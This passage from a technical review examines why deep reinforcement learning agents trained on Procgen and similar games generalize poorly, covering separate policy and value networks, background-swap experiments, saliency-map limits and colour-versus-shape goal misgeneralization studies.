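where L_A is the average of (A_θ(s, a) − Â)², the squared error of the network's advantage predictions. A separate value network learns to predict the discounted reward that actually followed each observation. The target  comes from the value network's predictions:

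δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

Each δ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the value network predicted. The setting λ, here 0.95, reduces the weight of later steps. The value network thus influences which actions the policy learns to prefer, but its errors never directly change the policy's encoder. Training makes one pass over each batch of experience for the policy network and nine for the value network.

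### Hiding the order of observations

An extended version called IDAAC (the I stands for "invariant") also tries to remove information about the remaining time from the policy's features. A second small network, the discriminator, receives the features of two images from the same episode and estimates the probability D that the first image came earlier. The encoder learns to make this impossible by minimising

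L_E = −½·log D − ½·log(1 − D)

which is smallest when D = ½, meaning that the discriminator can only guess. On Procgen this loss gets a weight of just 0.001. Features that reveal how many steps remain would also reveal which image came first, so hiding the order should hide the remaining time.

The loss probably works better against some background cues than others. A landscape that scrolls as the character runs reveals the order of two images, so the loss discourages the encoder from tracking it. A plain black sky looks the same throughout a level and reveals nothing about order, so the encoder can keep a feature for "black sky" without increasing the loss. That feature would cause the damage in the Ninja example.

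Raileanu and Fergus expect their approach to help most in games where the agent sees only part of the level, has a goal to reach and plays levels of varying length. They acknowledge they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage improves generalization.

### Results on Procgen and control tasks

Their main comparison uses 200 training levels in each of the 16 Procgen games. Scores are relative to PPO, which gets 100, and are averaged over the games. The strongest competitor was Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), which also has a separate value network. Unlike DAAC, PPG periodically pauses policy training to train the policy's encoder to predict value as well, while keeping the action probabilities roughly constant.

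Over ten runs, PPG scored 152.2 ± 5.8 (standard deviation) on new levels, DAAC 162.3 ± 6.2 and IDAAC 163.7 ± 6.1. The best method based on altering images scored 139.7. On the training levels, PPG scored highest with 144.5, against 131.0 for DAAC and 132.2 for IDAAC, so DAAC beat PPG only on new levels. Hiding the order of observations added 1.4 points to DAAC's score on new levels, much less than the variation between runs.

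The averages depend heavily on two games. PPO scores only 3.7 in BigFish and 5.2 in Plunder, so modest gains in points become large percentages. DAAC's 17.8 in BigFish is 481% of PPO's score, and its 20.7 in Plunder is 398%. Without these two games, DAAC and PPG both average about 130%, calculated from the published averages. Neither BigFish, where the agent eats smaller fish, nor Plunder resembles the Ninja example, where the agent has to reach a distant goal. DAAC scored 15% more than PPO in Ninja and 7% more in CoinRun. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends scaling by each game's minimum and maximum scores instead of PPO's score, which also allows comparisons with methods that don't build on PPO.

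Raileanu and Fergus also compared DAAC with two variants. One kept the separate value network but made the policy network predict value instead of the advantage. The other used a single network for the policy, value and advantage. Over five runs, DAAC did better than both variants in most games and about equally well in CaveFlyer and Maze. This suggests that a separate value network isn't enough if the policy's encoder still learns from value, and that adding advantage prediction to a shared network doesn't cancel the harm from learning value. But the variants also did worse on the training levels, so some of DAAC's benefit comes from learning those levels better.

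The same methods were compared on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with videos playing in the background. The video for each episode was chosen from a list, with 80% of the environments used for training and the other 20% for testing. DAAC and IDAAC got more reward on the test videos than PPO, PPG and the image-altering method. Episodes in the suite all have the same length, so differences in level length can't explain this result. However, the test videos were new to the agents, so DAAC may just have handled unfamiliar scenery better.

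### Does value have to stay out of the policy's encoder?

Later experiments cast doubt on the ranking and on part of the explanation. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran DAAC and IDAAC with the original code and could reproduce the published scores only by using different settings for different games. Raileanu and Fergus had reported using the same settings for every game. With shared settings, both methods fell behind PPG, and DAAC's score in Plunder dropped from 20.7 to 5.6, barely above PPO's.

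Moon and colleagues then tried nearly the opposite remedy. Their method, Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), goes back to a single shared encoder but trains it on value less often and with more data. It updates the policy for 32 rounds while holding the value predictions roughly constant. It then trains the value function on all the stored data, about 520,000 steps instead of the 16,000 in one round, while holding the policy roughly constant.

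| Method | How the policy's encoder learns from value | Test score, Raileanu and Fergus | Test score, Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | every round | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | at intervals, from a large store of data | 152.2 ± 5.8 | 160.3 ± 6.3 |
| DAAC | not at all; it predicts the advantage | 162.3 ± 6.2 | 136.7 ± 7.6 |
| IDAAC | not at all; it also hides the order | 163.7 ± 6.1 | 129.9 ± 7.8 |
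| DCPG with an extra, separate value network | at intervals, from a large store of data | – | 174.4 ± 4.9 |
| DCPG | at intervals, from a large store of data | – | 184.5 ± 5.2 |

When they also trained the encoder to recognise which actions and next images fit together, the score rose to 202.2 ± 10.2.

DCPG's strong results suggest that learning from value does not always fill the policy with misleading features. The harm may instead come from fitting value to small batches of recent experience. Moon and colleagues measured how much an update that improves the value prediction for one image also improves it for others. In most games this carry-over weakened as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 200, which they take as a sign that the network was memorising individual images. DCPG had more carry-over than PPG in 12 of the 16 games.

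Larger batches only remove coincidences specific to a few recent episodes. If black levels happen to be short across all 200 training levels, collecting more steps from those levels won't help. DCPG's advantage also depended on the game. It did better than DAAC in Climber and Jumper but slightly worse in Ninja, and in CoinRun it scored 8.5, below PPO's 8.8 and DAAC's 9.3.

Garcin and colleagues measured how much information the features held about the level's identity. In PPO agents trained on 200 Procgen levels, giving the policy its own network reduced this information in the policy's features by 20%, while the value network's features held 35% more than the shared ones had, as the asymmetry predicts. They also tried an auxiliary objective called MICo, which arranges features so that the distance between two situations reflects their difference in value. Applying MICo to the policy's encoder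 in PPO raised the share of available level information that the features captured from 52% to 85%. It generally lowered scores across the algorithms they tested.

Two of their other results fit the original account less well. Separate networks improved PPO's training and test scores without any advantage prediction, and adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference. The separated agents also did better than a shared network with four times as many parameters. However, the value network made nine passes over each batch and the policy network made one, whereas the shared network made three, so separation may not explain all of the improvement. *DNA* (2022), which also gives PPO two networks, reports a normalised score of 0.65 on Procgen's hard mode against 0.49 for ordinary PPO, but from only one run of each.

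The policy features of PPG and DCPG also captured about 76% of the available level information, far more than the 52% in separated PPO, even though both methods generalise better. To explain this, Garcin and colleagues split what the features Z reveal about value V into two parts:

I(Z; V) = I(Z; V | L) + [ I(Z; L) − I(Z; L | V) ]

I is mutual information, and L is the level's identity. The first term measures what the features reveal about value once the level is known, such as being close to the goal. The bracket measures the information tied to particular levels, such as black meaning short. They varied the amount of data that PPG used when training the policy's encoder on value. Test scores rose only when the batches were large and varied, and the policy's features then held more information about value. Larger batches probably favour the first term, so the encoder learns more that applies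 in every level, even if it also picks up some level-specific details.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that in BigFish, Heist, Miner and several other games, keeping the value signal out of the policy's encoder made the policy's early updates vary along fewer independent directions.

Knowing the level can help the value function, even if it is risky for the policy. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a value function can't tell levels apart. In the Ninja example, it would predict the average, about 9.64, for both openings. If the agent wasted a step in the black level, it would still earn 9.75, more than predicted, so training would make wasting a step more likely. If it moved right at once in the blue level, it would earn 9.51, less than predicted, so training would make the best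 action less likely. These errors cancel out on average, but they can make learning slower and less stable.

Liu and colleagues propose giving the value function the level's index number and leaving the policy unchanged. Two versions of this method raised the normalised return by 21.2% and 40.8% on 600 unseen levels of each Procgen game. The policy never receives the number, so it can still play new levels. Since the value function no longer has to identify the level from the image, it should rely less on the background. However, higher scores alone don't show that the encoder has stopped representing the background.

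## What shows that trained agents depend on backgrounds?

The most direct test is to change only the background in a trained agent's levels. If the agent's score falls, its actions must depend on the background, but the cause could be a false association between background and reward or just an unfamiliar background. Most of the tests below use backgrounds that were absent from training, so they are strong evidence that unfamiliar backgrounds lower agents' scores but weak evidence of false associations.

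### Changing the scenery of a single level

Lee and colleagues trained PPO agents for 100 million steps on one CoinRun level, which had two moving obstacles and a blue desert in the background. They then replaced the desert with 26 other backgrounds, including a seabed, a grassland and several views of space, without changing the layout. The agents' average success rate over three runs fell from 100% to 34.6%. Standard remedies for overfitting (dropout, weight penalties and batch normalisation) didn't help, but some ways of altering the training images did.

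The agents had no memory, so they couldn't replay a memorized sequence of button presses. They had to choose each action from the current image, and pixels with no effect on the game were enough to mislead them.

To examine the networks' internal features, the researchers recorded people playing with different backgrounds and fed the recordings to the trained agents. They matched each frame with the desert background to the frame in another recording whose features were most similar, then matched that frame back to the most similar desert frame. If a network represents the same situation in the same way regardless of background, the second match should be within one step of the original frame. This happened for only 18.9% of frames with plain PPO, compared with 67.8% with the best network they tested. Plain PPO's encoder apparently gives the same place in the level quite different features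 when the background changes, as you would expect if unfamiliar pixels cause the failure.

They found a similar drop in a 3D maze, where agents had 90 seconds to collect objects worth ten points each. Plain PPO agents scored about 350 points with the walls and floors they had trained on and 55 with new ones. Training on 16 combinations of walls and floors raised the score with new ones to 218.

A larger CoinRun test by Lee and colleagues is closer to ordinary use but harder to interpret. The agents trained on 500 levels with half of the artwork, including 17 of the 34 backgrounds, and then played 1,000 new levels with the other half. Plain PPO succeeded 96.2% of the time in training. Lee and colleagues published its result on the new levels only as a curve, which lies well below the 58.7% of their own method. Cobbe and colleagues' agents, which used the same type of network and also trained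 on 500 levels, solved about 80% of new levels with familiar artwork. Unfamiliar artwork therefore probably lowers a plain agent's success rate by more than 20 percentage points, although the two experiments differ in other ways. We can't tell how much of this drop is due to the backgrounds, because the grounds, characters and obstacles were new too, and an agent that doesn't recognise a new kind of obstacle will run into it whatever the background.

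### New backgrounds and new levels tested separately

Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modified Procgen to give all 200 training levels of a game the same background. In several games they also fixed the look of the walls or characters. They then tested the agents on the same levels with other backgrounds, and on new levels with the training background.

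In Heist, plain PPO agents scored an average of 9.2 in training, 5.18 with new backgrounds and 4.13 in new levels. In Chaser, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, they averaged 5.63 in training, 0.87 with new backgrounds and 4.83 in new levels. The Chaser agents could therefore handle mazes they had never seen, but they played very badly when the background changed.

The table gives the scores for ten games, averaged over five runs. The last column is for agents that trained on the new backgrounds from the start.

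| Game | Training levels and background | Same levels, new backgrounds | New levels, same background | Agents trained on the new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 12.31 | 1.82 | 11.14 | 9.85 |
| FruitBot | 30.20 | 11.78 | 28.26 | 29.69 |
| Jumper | 8.97 | 3.30 | 7.38 | 8.67 |
| CoinRun | 9.61 | 5.42 | 8.64 | 7.20 |
| Chaser | 5.63 | 0.87 | 4.83 | 3.04 |
| BigFish | 13.89 | 3.40 | 7.43 | 13.22 |
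| Dodgeball | 7.76 | 2.17 | 3.78 | 5.74 |
| Maze | 9.75 | 6.52 | 6.79 | 8.08 |
| Heist | 9.20 | 5.18 | 4.13 | 7.33 |
| Plunder | 7.15 | 6.87 | 5.94 | 6.05 |

The results are most striking in Climber, where agents kept 90% of their score in new levels, so they had clearly learned to play the game, but lost 85% of it when only the background changed. CoinRun agents scored 5.42 with new backgrounds, barely above the 5 points that an agent earns without seeing the screen. In Heist and Plunder, new levels lowered scores more than new backgrounds did. Random button presses earn about 3.5 in Heist, so the Heist agents had learned very little that worked in other levels.

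Some of the loss with new backgrounds has causes other than unfamiliarity. Certain backgrounds make objects hard to see, and a varied set takes longer to learn than a single background. The last column helps separate these effects. In CoinRun, agents lost 4.2 points when the background changed, but agents trained on the new backgrounds scored only 7.2. Unfamiliarity therefore accounts for perhaps 1.8 of the 4.2 points. In FruitBot, it accounts for nearly all of the loss, since agents could learn to play almost as well with the new backgrounds as with the old one.

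The drops were also much smaller when the agents had trained with several backgrounds. Ko and Ok tested this in three games, using scenery from Procgen's overhead-view games as the new backgrounds. In Climber, the score fell by 19% after training on several backgrounds and by 84% after training on one. In Jumper it fell by 20% instead of 62%, and in Ninja by 16% instead of 61%. But training scores in all three games were lower with several backgrounds. In Heist, PPO agents that trained with 15 backgrounds averaged only 6.53.

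### Changing one visual setting at a time

The most controlled background swaps are in *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026), which uses a platform game built for this purpose. It defines 34 pairs of training and test settings. Each pair differs in a single visual property, such as the background, the lighting or the look of the character, while the physics and rewards stay the same. The researchers trained a plain PPO agent ten times for each pair and counted an attempt as a success if the character got almost as far to the right as possible.

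| Training background | Test background | Success in training | Success in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Black | Visual noise | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Black | 128 different images | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Red, green and blue | Purple, lime and indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| One image | Another image | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Three images | Another image | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Agents that had trained only on black backgrounds did very badly when the background changed to purple, but agents that had trained with three background images did just as well with a fourth. This is probably because a picture contains many irrelevant colours and edges that an agent must learn to ignore, while a plain black background has none. Training with Procgen's black background option may therefore leave an agent unable to cope when it first sees any other background.

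The agents that were moved from a black background to a purple one did much worse than a player unable to see the screen would have done. Always holding the right and jump buttons succeeds 59% of the time in this game, though it earns a very low score because jumping is penalised. The trained agents got less than half as far against purple as against black, so the new colour did more than disrupt the timing of a few jumps.

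Cherepanov and colleagues prove that such a drop can only come from the way the agent responds to the images. If ξ stands for the visual settings, s for the state of the game and o for the image, the agent effectively plays by the rule

π_ξ(a|s) = ∫ π(a|o) O_ξ(do|s)

where O_ξ gives the probability of each image that the game might draw for state s. The rule averages the agent's action probabilities over those images. The agent's return with settings ξ equals the return of π_ξ in the underlying game, so the gap between two backgrounds is exactly the gap between two ways of playing the same game. The proof covers agents that act on the current image alone. It explains where the loss comes from, but not why the agent plays differently.

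Success fell much less when one image replaced another in KAGE-Bench (0.94 to 0.85) than it did in CoinRun (100% to 34.6%). Differences between the games could explain this. Touching an obstacle in CoinRun ends the level, while an attempt in KAGE-Bench always runs until time is up, so a mistake may lose only time. Lee and colleagues also tried 26 backgrounds, some very unlike a desert. In addition, the KAGE-Bench figures are the best success rates reached at any point in training, averaged over the ten runs, which makes the test results look better than those of a typical finished agent.

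Other visual changes also reduce agents' success. Turning every colour into its opposite on the colour wheel cut success from 0.86 to 0.01, and changing the platforms from cyan to red cut it to 0.32. Across the benchmark, image filters and lighting reduced performance more on average than backgrounds did. This ranking may not carry over to other games, because the researchers chose the pairs after a trial run with the same kind of agent. But it fits the idea that these agents depend on the exact pixel values they trained with, anywhere in the image.

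### Confusion or a false association?

Ko and Ok's main experiment and the KAGE-Bench tests with black backgrounds used a single background in training, so the background couldn't distinguish easier levels from harder ones. Even large drops in performance are therefore evidence only that agents fail with unfamiliar scenery.

Lee and colleagues' single desert could still have been a useful cue if it scrolled, like the clouds in Sonic. Replacing it would then have removed a landmark as well as added unfamiliar pixels, and the 34.6% figure doesn't show which mattered more. An experimenter could find out by keeping the desert and shifting it sideways. The agent would already have seen everything in the picture, so a large drop in performance would suggest that it had been using the desert to track its position.

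Training with several backgrounds doesn't solve the problem if the test backgrounds are new. The agent may well have learned that levels with desert backgrounds are easy. When a nebula replaces the desert, the agent loses this false cue and also faces an unfamiliar background.

Adding backgrounds without adding training levels can also reduce one problem while worsening the other. The agent gets more practice at ignoring scenery, but each background appears in fewer levels, so chance associations between background and return become stronger. With 200 levels, three backgrounds would explain about 1% of the variation in return by chance, and 34 would explain 17%. An agent that copes well with new backgrounds may therefore have had more opportunity to learn false associations with the old ones.

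### Exchanging familiar backgrounds

To show that an agent relies on a background as a sign of reward, an experimenter has to use backgrounds and levels the agent already knows and change only which background appears in which level.

Outside reinforcement learning, Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats, and it got 95.0% right. When they tested it on dark dogs and bright cats, it got 40.3% right. It had seen dogs, cats, bright fur and dark fur in training, but not in these combinations. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the classifier must often have been answering according to brightness.

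The same idea would work in a game. In the earlier example, where levels with blue skies happened to be harder, the experimenter would take an easy level with a black sky and make the sky blue. If the agent then predicts a lower value for the opening scene, or hesitates at jumps it used to make, it has probably learned an association with blue. If it plays as before, any such association did not affect its play in that level.

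A lower score after the backgrounds are exchanged would not be enough to show that the agent had used them as a reward cue. The agent has seen the layout and the sky before, but never together, and the new combination could itself lower the score. Doing worse than chance is also weaker evidence in a game than in a classification task. The KAGE-Bench agents did worse than a player who holds down two buttons, even though their black background had predicted nothing.

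A better experiment would compare swaps between backgrounds that had the same average return in training with swaps between backgrounds whose average returns were very different. Both kinds of swap create new combinations, but only the second changes the return that the background predicts. If the second kind changes the predicted value more, and in the direction that the training averages suggest, unfamiliar combinations are an unlikely explanation.

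An agent may also use the background to recognise a particular level and recall a memorised route. An experimenter could reveal this too by swapping backgrounds with equal returns and looking for actions that belong to the other level, such as jumping on solid ground where the other level has a pit.

None of the background swaps described so far takes this form. Raileanu and Fergus's test with changed backgrounds came fairly close, but it measured changes in the networks' outputs rather than lost reward.

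The available tools help only in part:

- The US Army Research Lab's extension can withhold backgrounds, but it doesn't exchange familiar ones between levels. It also can't withhold anything in Chaser, where Ko and Ok found one of the largest drops. Its documentation lists the accompanying paper as still in progress.
- C-Procgen, by Tan and colleagues, lets users read a level's settings and change them between attempts, which would help in finding pairs of easy and hard levels. It comes with no standard test procedure.
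- The game behind KAGE-Bench is probably the easiest starting point. Its configuration file includes both backgrounds and physics, so an experimenter could give the harder physics a purple background in training and swap the colours afterwards. The published pairs keep the physics fixed, so they don't test this.

### What saliency maps can add

Saliency maps seem to be a quicker way to check for this dependence, because researchers can make them without altering the game. Lee and colleagues made them for their CoinRun agents using Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activations, weighted by how strongly they influence the output. The maps of plain PPO agents highlighted obstacles and coins when the background was the familiar desert, but with new backgrounds the highlighted area sometimes spread across much of the screen.

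They measured the spread with entropy, which is higher when a map is spread more evenly. Entropy rose from 2.77 with the desert background to 3.54 with new backgrounds. If they used natural logarithms, these values correspond to maps spread evenly over about 16 and 34 cells.

The maps from the familiar level showed the agent attending to the right objects, yet it failed about two times in three when the desert changed. A map shows only how the network responds to the current image, so a map that looks right in training is little evidence of how the agent will perform with other scenery.

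A map that does highlight the background is also weak evidence. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to prove wrong. If a map highlights a cloud, one person may conclude that the agent uses it to judge speed and another that the agent has mistaken it for an enemy, and the map is compatible with both. They propose treating each explanation as a hypothesis about what would happen if the game were different, then changing the game to check. They tested claims about Atari games this way, using three types of map, and concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring than for explaining. The Sonic maps that highlighted clouds are a good reason to move the clouds and measure the score, but they can't replace that experiment.

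Another team of researchers studied the features inside a network trained on CoinRun. They identified groups of activations that responded to particular kinds of object and measured how much each one raised or lowered the predicted value. In an agent that failed about one level in 200, most of these features were easy to interpret, with separate ones for objects such as coins, saws and enemies. The background still caused occasional mistakes. Once, the agent's estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. Another time, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the crouching character looked like a saw against a mottled background. Neither error lasted long enough to affect how the agent played.

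By contrast, the features of an agent trained on only 100 levels focused on irrelevant background objects. Its predicted value rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorised how many steps were left. Although this concerns the value function and not the policy, it is some of the most suggestive evidence that agents use scenery as a cue to reward, because the scenery was familiar and the network connected it to value.

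The same researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of them judged how many of each agent's features made sense. A feature that treated background objects as important counted against the agent. On average, they approved of 20% of the features of agents trained on 100 levels and 84% for agents trained on 100,000. The judgements were very subjective. For one of the 100-level agents, one researcher approved of 52.5% of the features and the other of 8.75%. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear.

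Their best evidence came from editing the strong agent's weights by hand so that it no longer responded to the feature for saws. The share of levels it failed by hitting a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures caused by enemies hardly changed. The feature therefore helped the agent avoid saws, but it wasn't the agent's only way of detecting them, because making the saws invisible raised the share to 32.2%. They made similar edits for enemies moving left, but not for the background features of the 100-level agent. Removing those features and replaying the training levels would show whether that agent's success depended on the backgrounds.

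## Do agents recognise the goal by its colour?

Colour can also mislead an agent about which object earns the reward. If that object is yellow in every training level, the agent may learn to look for anything yellow. Although this colour belongs to the goal, the scenery may still influence which colour cue the agent learns.

### A yellow gem or a red line

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) changed Procgen's Maze game so that the mouse looks for a yellow diagonal line instead of cheese. They trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then put a yellow gem and a red line in each new maze. The agent took the gem in 89% of 102 test runs. In an earlier version of the experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem.

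This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent still acts competently in a new situation but pursues something its designers didn't intend. (In other experiments by the same team, the agent learned where the coin or cheese usually was, which is a different kind of cue.)

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, went back to the original code and found that objects can disappear when the game shrinks its images. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. The mazes have up to 25 squares on a side, so a square may be only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image made the line disappear in about half of them and the gem in about a fifth.

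Suppose an agent has no preference, goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random if it sees both or neither. It would take the gem 65% of the time, just because the gem is visible more often. An agent that always went for a visible yellow gem, and otherwise reached either object equally often, would take it 90% of the time. The published figure of 89% is much closer to 90% than to 65%, so the agent probably did favour yellow.

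But the agent had little opportunity to favour a shape. In the largest mazes, an object still visible after the shrinking was one to four coloured pixels, and at that size a line looks much like a gem.

### A smaller maze and a thousand agents

To give the agents a fairer choice, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the game. Every maze is 5 by 5, so each square is about 13 pixels wide, large enough for the shapes to be visible. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, and removed dead ends so that an agent never has to cross one object to reach the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

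The study measured competence and preference separately, because an agent that wanders at random might otherwise look like one with no preference. Competence is measured by the average number of steps to reach an object, which is about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. Preference is measured by how often the agent reaches a given object before the other. A competent agent heading for one object will sometimes step on the other by accident. When the yellow line was paired with an invisible object, an agent stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time, so the study counts 80% as a full preference.

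The first 100 agents were trained to reach a yellow line in mazes with Procgen's usual textured backgrounds. They differed only in their random seed, which determined both the network's initial weights and the training levels. In 1,000 new mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line, most agents remained competent and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, but several competent agents had no preference.

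The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the same agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and nearly all remained competent. If the original experiment had used a green line, many agents might have seemed to recognise the goal by its shape. With a blue line, the agents preferred the gem, but some took much longer to reach either object.

### Detecting yellow through one channel

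The explanation may lie in how computers store colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. The pure colours in these experiments look like this:

| Colour | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 255 |
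| White | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a black background, an agent can find a yellow line by looking for bright pixels in the red channel, in the green channel or in both. All three methods work equally well in training.

An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and the channel it uses affects its later choices. An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line on black, because both colours have a value of 0 in that channel, so it should go to the yellow gem. A green line looks the same to it as the yellow line it was trained on, so it should prefer that line to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that preferred the green line had learned to find yellow through the green channel, while those that preferred the gem had used the red one.

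Shape still has to play some part in this explanation. The yellow gem is as bright in the green channel as the green line, so an agent that used this channel and ignored shape would have no reason to prefer the line.

### How backgrounds may influence the choice

If some agents relied on the red channel, they should have preferred the red line to the yellow gem, but this pattern didn't appear with textured backgrounds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the backgrounds are the reason. Maze has nine background textures, whose colours are unevenly distributed across the three channels, which can make an object stand out more in one channel than in another. For example, if the textures make yellow harder to pick out in the red channel, most agents will learn to use the green channel, and a red line won't attract them.

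To test this, they trained 100 new agents on pure black backgrounds and tested them on black backgrounds too. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. The agents that preferred red were somewhat less competent, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or the mouse. Grey backgrounds also removed the difference between red and green, but made agents much less competent in the tests.

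These results support the hypothesis but do not settle it, because a black background removes all variety from the scenery as well as the imbalance between colour channels. A more specific test would keep the textures but swap their red and green values. If the imbalance is responsible, agents trained with the swapped textures should treat red lines roughly as the original agents treated green ones.

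If the hypothesis is right, backgrounds can influence what an agent learns about its goal even when they are uncorrelated with reward and look the same in testing as in training. The background-swap tests might not reveal this, because they change the background only after training, when it would already have had its effect.

### How much does the channel explain?

If an agent relies on the green channel, it should prefer a green line to a red one, and also a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested whether these two preferences were correlated in the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. The relationship was weaker than they had expected. In a regression, an agent's preference between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

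Some agents clearly don't fit the colour explanation. One, called Agent-8894 after its random seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned to recognise lines by their shape while also favouring green.

In another experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. The researchers expected no misgeneralization because only the red channel shows the goal. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each. The researchers have no explanation for this, though some agents may avoid anything bright in the green channel. In related tests, agents seemed to steer away from green and blue lines, perhaps because they mistook the lines for walls.

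The paper's abstract attributes the agents' behaviour to their choice of channel. Its conclusion attributes only part of the behaviour to that choice, which fits the evidence better.

### Agents that differ only in their random seed

The choice of channel seems to be largely a matter of luck. To see how far luck can go, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three channels, so there are more ways to find it. They gave every agent 11 different pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each pair, and looked for unusual behaviour:

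- Agent-439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent.
- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue, although it strongly favoured purple lines.
- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 had no preference between a white line and a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference at all and was highly competent in every test.

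The most extreme cases are real differences between agents, even though a search through this many results will always find some oddities. Each test used 1,000 levels, so chance would rarely move a measured preference by more than about three percentage points. It is much less certain how common such agents are, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.005% to 1%.

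The experiment also can't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the training levels, since the seed changed both. Whichever matters more, a result from one trained agent may not hold for another that differs only in its seed.

### Robot arms and a larger maze experiment

An earlier experiment with simulated robots also suggests that agents can find a goal through one colour channel. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained robot arms to reach a red ball, then added a second object to the scene. The Jaco arm, controlled from camera images alone, reached the ball 99.5% of the time when the ball was alone. Success fell to 72.0% with a blue ball nearby, 28.1% with a yellow ball and 27.4% with a red cube.

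A second object of any colour is unfamiliar to these agents, which may explain the drop with the blue ball. The yellow ball did far more harm, almost as much as the red cube. Unlike the blue ball, it is bright in the red channel. Dai and colleagues conclude that the Jaco agents were mainly looking for large areas with a lot of red. Agents controlling a different arm, Fetch, were hardly affected by the blue ball and much less affected by the yellow one.

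The researchers also trained agents while randomly changing the colours and textures of everything except the ball. After this training, Jaco agents that also received the positions and speeds of the arm's joints succeeded 98.7% of the time with the yellow ball and 97.0% with the red cube, compared with 45.1% and 25.8% without the random changes. Varied scenery can therefore teach an agent to identify its goal more precisely, probably because large red areas keep appearing where there is no reward. The extra objects also did little harm to agents trained this way with only the camera, but these agents succeeded only 65.0% of the time with the ordinary scenery.

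In the closest later experiment to the yellow-line test, shape usually mattered more than colour. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in 8 by 8 mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and the other 96 learned two goals in sequence. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

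The strength of the effect depended on the goal's shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black had the least influence of any colour or shape, probably because the walls were black too. An agent that went to everything black would keep walking into walls, so agents with black goals relied on shape.

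An agent that had learned to reach a blue diamond still favoured blue things and diamonds after further training on a red cross. If the two goals shared a feature, the further training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent's preferences can therefore depend on rewards from earlier training as well as on the objects currently in front of it.

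Larger images don't fully explain why shape mattered more here. Each square was 16 pixels wide, far wider than in the original yellow-line experiment but only slightly wider than the 13 pixels in the simplified one, where most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. The experiments also used different networks, objects and backgrounds. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so they couldn't measure directly how much the seed matters. Their coloured goals were red or blue, each of which uses a single channel, so they didn't test which channel agents rely on when a colour uses more than one, as yellow does.

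### Is colour a nuisance here?

A background is clearly a nuisance feature, but the colour of the goal may not be, because every rewarded object in training was both yellow and a line. An agent that learned to go to yellow things would earn the same reward as one that learned to go to lines.

More training levels weaken chance associations between backgrounds and reward, but they wouldn't help here, because another 100,000 mazes with yellow lines would contain no evidence about red lines or yellow gems. To teach the agent that colour is irrelevant, its designers would have to reward it for reaching lines of several colours, preferably with unrewarded yellow gems nearby.

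It is therefore odd to call the choice of the gem a mistake unless the designers wanted the agent to seek lines. Koch and colleagues accept this, and call the choice undesirable only if the agent was meant to collect objects of a certain shape. But they argue that this ambiguity is what makes the problem difficult, since designers often intend something that the training rewards don't fully express.

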